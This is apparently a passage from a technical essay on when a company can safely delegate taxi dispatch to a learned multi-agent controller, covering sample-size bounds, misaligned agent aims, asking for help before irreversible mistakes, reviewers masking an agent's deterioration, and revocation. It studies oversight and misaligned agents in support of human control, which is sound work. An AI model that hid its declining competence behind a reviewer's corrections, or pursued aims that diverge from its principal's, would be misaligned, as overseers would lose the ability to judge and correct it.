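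Gai and Shi's main result is a sample size that does not grow exponentially with the number of agents, even with infinitely many states. It is of order $H^9d^3/\varepsilon^4$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $d$ is the number of features for each agent. With 10 states, two actions per agent, ten steps and $\varepsilon = 1$, this is about 8 trillion samples, ignoring constants. An earlier method in their comparison, which uses a different kind of uncertainty set, needs about $100{,}000 \times 2^N$ samples for $N$ agents. By these formulas, the new method needs fewer samples only when there are 27 or more agents.

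Learning a robust policy from ordinary operation is harder. Gai and Shi point out that a learner that can sample only the nominal environment generally can't achieve regret that grows more slowly than time, even with a single agent. For example, if a permit is never withdrawn in normal traffic, the company gets no experience of working without it. Gai and Shi therefore let the learner also interact with deliberately adverse versions of the environment. This is practical in a simulator, but a company can't create worst-case conditions in a real city.

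### Comparing the bound with the fallback

To decide whether to delegate, the company measures the fallback's loss against the same comparison policy used in the controller's loss bound. If the bound is no larger than the fallback's loss, the controller is at least as good as the fallback, with the stated confidence. The table uses the two-car budget.

| Fallback's loss | Room above the floor | Samples per pair to certify the controller |
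|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 3.2 | 22,000 |
| 2.5 | 0.7 | 450,000 |
| 2.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 million |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 22 million |
| 1.5 | None | No number is enough |

If the fallback loses 2.5, the company needs about 18 million samples across the 40 pairs, or 450,000 per pair. Lobel and Parr's tighter bound would reduce this to about 197,000 per pair. But the company rarely knows the fallback's loss exactly. If the estimate of 2.5 could be 0.3 too high, the company has to use 2.2, which raises the original requirement to about 1.4 million per pair. Studying the dispatcher may therefore be a cheaper way to reach a decision than collecting more traffic data.

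If the fallback loses 1.5, the company has to change something other than the sample size. Adding a variable for whether anyone has cut the driver off would remove the floor, as the earlier budget showed. The company could also keep the controller away from situations where the model is unreliable, or improve the fallback, for example by showing the dispatcher the controller's plan and letting him decide.

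A different calculation sometimes works when this one fails. If the fallback is the incumbent, the company can measure its value directly and needs the model only to predict the controller's value, which removes the factor of two from the loss bound. Suppose the fallback's measured value is 7.8 and the model predicts 9.0 for the controller, a lead of 1.2. Persistent error can account for at most $90 \times 0.01 = 0.9$ of that lead, so the controller is better if sampling error accounts for no more than 0.3. Keeping sampling error that low takes about 613,000 samples per pair. The company cannot promise this result in advance because it learns whether the lead is large enough only after fitting the model.

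The fallback may be worse than the controller even when the company cannot certify the controller. On the independent driver's street, the controller loses 0.33, so a fallback that loses 1.5 is worse by 1.17. The company still cannot certify the controller there, because the upper bound on its loss has a floor of 1.8. To show that the fallback is better, the company would need a lower bound on the controller's loss that exceeds the fallback's loss. Without a certificate or such a lower bound, the comparison is undecided, and always keeping the fallback in such cases may greatly increase the loss.

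### Accuracy against misaligned aims

The calculation so far assumes that the controller maximises the right reward. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when someone should delegate to an agent whose aims may differ from theirs. In their account, the answer depends on the agent's accuracy, aims and reach (the options available to it).

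In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed and get nothing. Opening it earns her 2 on average. Bob can decide for her after learning one of the two values the box does not contain. However, his own payoff from opening it is either 4 higher or 3 lower than hers, with equal probability.

If Bob shared Alice's aims, the accuracy of his information would raise her average by 0.33, to 2.33. The misalignment between their aims reduces it by 0.42, to 1.92. The loss is larger than the gain, so she should decide for herself. Herrmann and colleagues reach the same decision with a scoring rule, but their published total omits two of Bob's gains, which makes the gap look much wider.

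Better information could reverse the decision without changing Bob's aims. If he could see inside the box, Alice would earn at least 3.17 by delegating. Misalignment resembles a persistent error because practice at predicting boxes does not remove it, but whether it rules out delegation depends on the agent's accuracy. This agrees with their general result that delegating one kind of decision can make sense even with substantial misalignment, although delegating every possible decision requires almost perfect alignment.

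Herrmann and colleagues show that an agent's reach, meaning its access to better options, can make it worth using even if it reasons no better than the principal. But the options that only a learned controller has are joint actions missing from the logs, and its model is least reliable for those actions.

With several principals, each with its own agent, a good model and good alignment may still not be enough. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, bound the principals' loss of average welfare by

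$$\underbrace{\frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat m_i\,(1-\mathrm{IA}_i)}_{\text{misaligned agents}} + r\Big[\underbrace{(w_0-w_\epsilon)}_{\text{individual mistakes}} + \underbrace{(1-\mathrm{CC})(w_\star-w_0)}_{\text{failure to cooperate}}\Big] + R.$$

$\mathrm{IA}_i$ measures how well agent $i$'s preferences match its principal's, from 0 to 1, and $\mathrm{CC}$ measures how well the agents cooperate. $w_\star$ is the highest average payoff the agents could reach, $w_0$ is the payoff in the worst equilibrium, and $w_\epsilon$ is the worst-case payoff when agents also make mistakes. $K$, $\hat m_i$ and $r$ adjust for payoff scales, and the remainder $R$ can be zero if the agents' and principals' scales correspond.

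Two driverless cars can each use a motorway or a coast road. A car alone on the motorway gets a payoff of 6, and a car alone on the coast road gets 2. If both use the motorway they get 3 each, and if both use the coast road they get nothing. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and the average payoff is 3. Splitting up would give an average of 4. If the passengers have the same payoffs as their cars, every agent is accurate and loyal, and the whole loss of 1 comes from a failure to cooperate. The cars could remove this loss by agreeing to take turns on the motorway, but not by gathering traffic data.

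Sourbut and colleagues also show that alignment is easier to estimate from data than capability. Their estimate of cooperation compares the lowest and highest average payoffs in the records, and gives only an upper limit. If both cars always take the motorway, every recorded average is 3. The ratio is then 1, which is consistent with perfect cooperation, although the true score is 0. The company cannot justify delegating with an upper limit on capability, because it needs to know that the agents are at least good enough.

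### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

The loss of 0.33 on the independent driver's street looks small because a discount factor of 0.9 gives almost no weight to anything more than 50 steps ahead. At $\gamma = 0.999$, his street has a value of 91, compared with 950 for the others. A company that uses a heavily discounted value can therefore certify a controller that will soon put it out of business.

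*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) calls a state a trap if the learner cannot recover from it. Suppose pressing one of two buttons gives a reward of 1 at every step, and pressing the other ends all reward forever. A learner that doesn't know which is which could find out by pressing one, but that press might be the one that ends all reward. Any algorithm will therefore have regret proportional to time in at least one of the two cases, even though its list of models includes the true one.

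Kosoy's solution is an advisor who can act for the learner. In her paper, "delegation" means that the learner hands a decision to the advisor, which in the taxi example means returning control to the fallback. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a model from those that are still plausible, and follow its best policy for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, check whether the advisor might take it according to every plausible model. If not, let the advisor act.
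3. Update the models' probabilities from what happens, and discard those that become too unlikely.

The advisor must never enter a trap and must sometimes take the best action. Under these conditions, with an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, the total regret grows like the horizon to the power of 3/4 and the number of requests like its fourth root. For a horizon of 10,000 steps, these are 1,000 and 10, ignoring constants. But the constants matter: with ten models, two actions and an advisor who takes the best action at least a tenth of the time, the bound becomes informative only beyond about 28 million steps, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is as low as 1.

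The theorem also assumes that the true system is one of the models on the list. If none of them includes the driver's memory, they may all predict that his street is safe, and then the algorithm will not delegate.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) does not use such a list. Its agent asks a mentor when the current state is unlike any it has seen, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar states. Both its regret and its number of requests grow sublinearly with time, so it asks for help less and less often.

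They measure regret against the mentor, who need not be optimal. If the mentor is a fallback that loses 2.5, the agent can also lose 2.5 without violating the guarantee. The company becomes independent of the dispatcher but has no assurance of better decisions. Under Kosoy's stronger assumptions, the learner can do better than its advisor.

The bound also weakens quickly as $k$, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state, increases. Regret grows like $T^{(2k+1)/(2k+2)}$, so halving the average regret bound takes 64 times as many steps when $k = 2$ and about four million times as many when $k = 10$.

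Their main assumption is that similar states call for similar actions. If the state description leaves out the driver's memory, a street where someone has just cut him off looks the same to the agent as it did the day before, so the agent does not ask. Both methods let a learner act safely while its epistemic error is still large, but they do not protect it from a persistent error that makes a dangerous situation look familiar.

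### When correction hides deterioration

A fallback that corrects the controller's mistakes can also hide them. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking. If an agent gets a share $q$ of its decisions right and a reviewer catches a share $c$ of its errors, the delivered success rate is

$$q + (1-q)\,c.$$

If a controller's own success rate falls from 90% to 70% while a dispatcher catches nine in ten of its errors, the delivered success rate falls only from 99% to 97%. A company that monitors delivered results will see this slight decline, but the dispatcher now has three times as many errors to catch, so the system may fail suddenly when the dispatcher is busy.

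In Azevedo's worked example, the agent's true success rate is 80%, and the delivered rate after review is 94%, which is about 18% higher. The example's figure of 35% overstates how much the reviewer inflates the agent's apparent competence. Azevedo's estimate of competence gives old evidence less weight and fills the gap with a default of zero, so it settles at 67% instead of 80%. Checking the agent more often would correct the estimate, but waiting longer would not, because old evidence loses weight as fast as new evidence arrives.

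The same formula gives how much review a target requires. If an agent is right 55% of the time, a reviewer catches 65% of its errors, and the company wants 80% success, the reviewer has to check about 85% of decisions. Even if the reviewer checks every decision, the success rate reaches only 84%, so a target of 90% would require a better agent or a better reviewer.

Masking also affects the data used to fit the model. If the logs record only the final decision, a refitted model describes the combined behavior of the controller and dispatcher, and its limit model is wrong about what the controller would do alone. The company should therefore record what the controller proposed, whether the dispatcher changed it, and what happened next.

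### Piloting and narrowing

A pilot makes sense when it is unclear whether the controller is better than the fallback and mistakes are recoverable. It measures the controller's value in the real system, so the model's error floor does not limit what the company can learn. If the controller's true advantage is 1.17 and the standard deviation between runs is 2, about 46 runs with the controller and 46 with the fallback would give the company an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The company should assign the runs at random and keep the dispatcher's corrections out of the controller's score.

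A pilot is the wrong choice if it could trigger the permanent loss it is meant to assess. If each step carries a 1% chance of losing the permit, a single 50-step run on the driver's street has a 39% chance of losing it. The company has to learn from a simulator or from the experience of others instead, or ask the dispatcher before each risky action.

Narrowing the controller's scope works best when the persistent error is concentrated in a few situations. Suppose the model is wrong only about the independent driver's street, and the company forbids the controller to go there. No policy can be worth more than 10 and the other streets are worth 9.5, so the ban lowers the best achievable value by at most 0.5. The floor from model error is now zero. The fallback loses 1.5, so 1.0 remains for epistemic error, and about 221,000 samples per pair are enough, whereas no number of samples was enough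 under the original scope.

Banning the street would not help if the driver's complaints also affected the others, so the company has to check that the excluded situations do not influence the rest of the system. It also has to check that the controller reliably recognises those situations. A ban would be pointless if it reduced performance by more than the fallback's whole loss, because the dispatcher could then do better than any policy within the narrower scope.

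### Time limits and revocation

Drift limits how long a certificate stays valid. Suppose the fallback loses 2.5 and the company has a million samples per pair, which bounds the controller's loss at 2.27. If each step lasts a minute and the transition probabilities drift by at most 0.0001 per day, the bound grows by $180 \times 0.0001 = 0.018$ per day. It passes 2.5 after about 12 days, assuming the fallback's loss stays the same. With unlimited initial data, the certificate would last about 38 days. After that, only newer data can renew it, so the company should base the length of a delegation on the drift rate rather than the size of its log.

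The company should revoke delegation if the controller's results show that it is worse than the fallback. It should also withdraw the certificate if an assumption behind it fails, even if earnings are still good. For example, the two-car budget assumes that the driver's memory changes his chance of complaining by at most 0.05. Suppose he never complained in the old logs but now complains on 40 of 500 steps, or 8%. The persistent error could then be $0.08 \times 0.2 = 0.016$, which would raise the floor to 2.88. That is more than the fallback loses, so the calculation would no longer support delegation. The company could then return control to the dispatcher or start a new assessment with a narrower scope.

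The right to revoke limits the damage only if someone can use it in time. If the company checks the controller every 50 steps and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a recoverable mistake can lose at most 50 in reward before the next check. The check may come too late to prevent a permanent mistake, so the controller needs approval before any action that could cause one.

Revoking the delegation also requires dispatchers who can still do the job. If they get out of practice and their loss rises from 2.5 to 4, the same calculation will favour the controller more strongly, even though the controller has not improved. The company therefore needs to let the dispatchers run the cars regularly, and to judge the controller against how well they could do when well practised.
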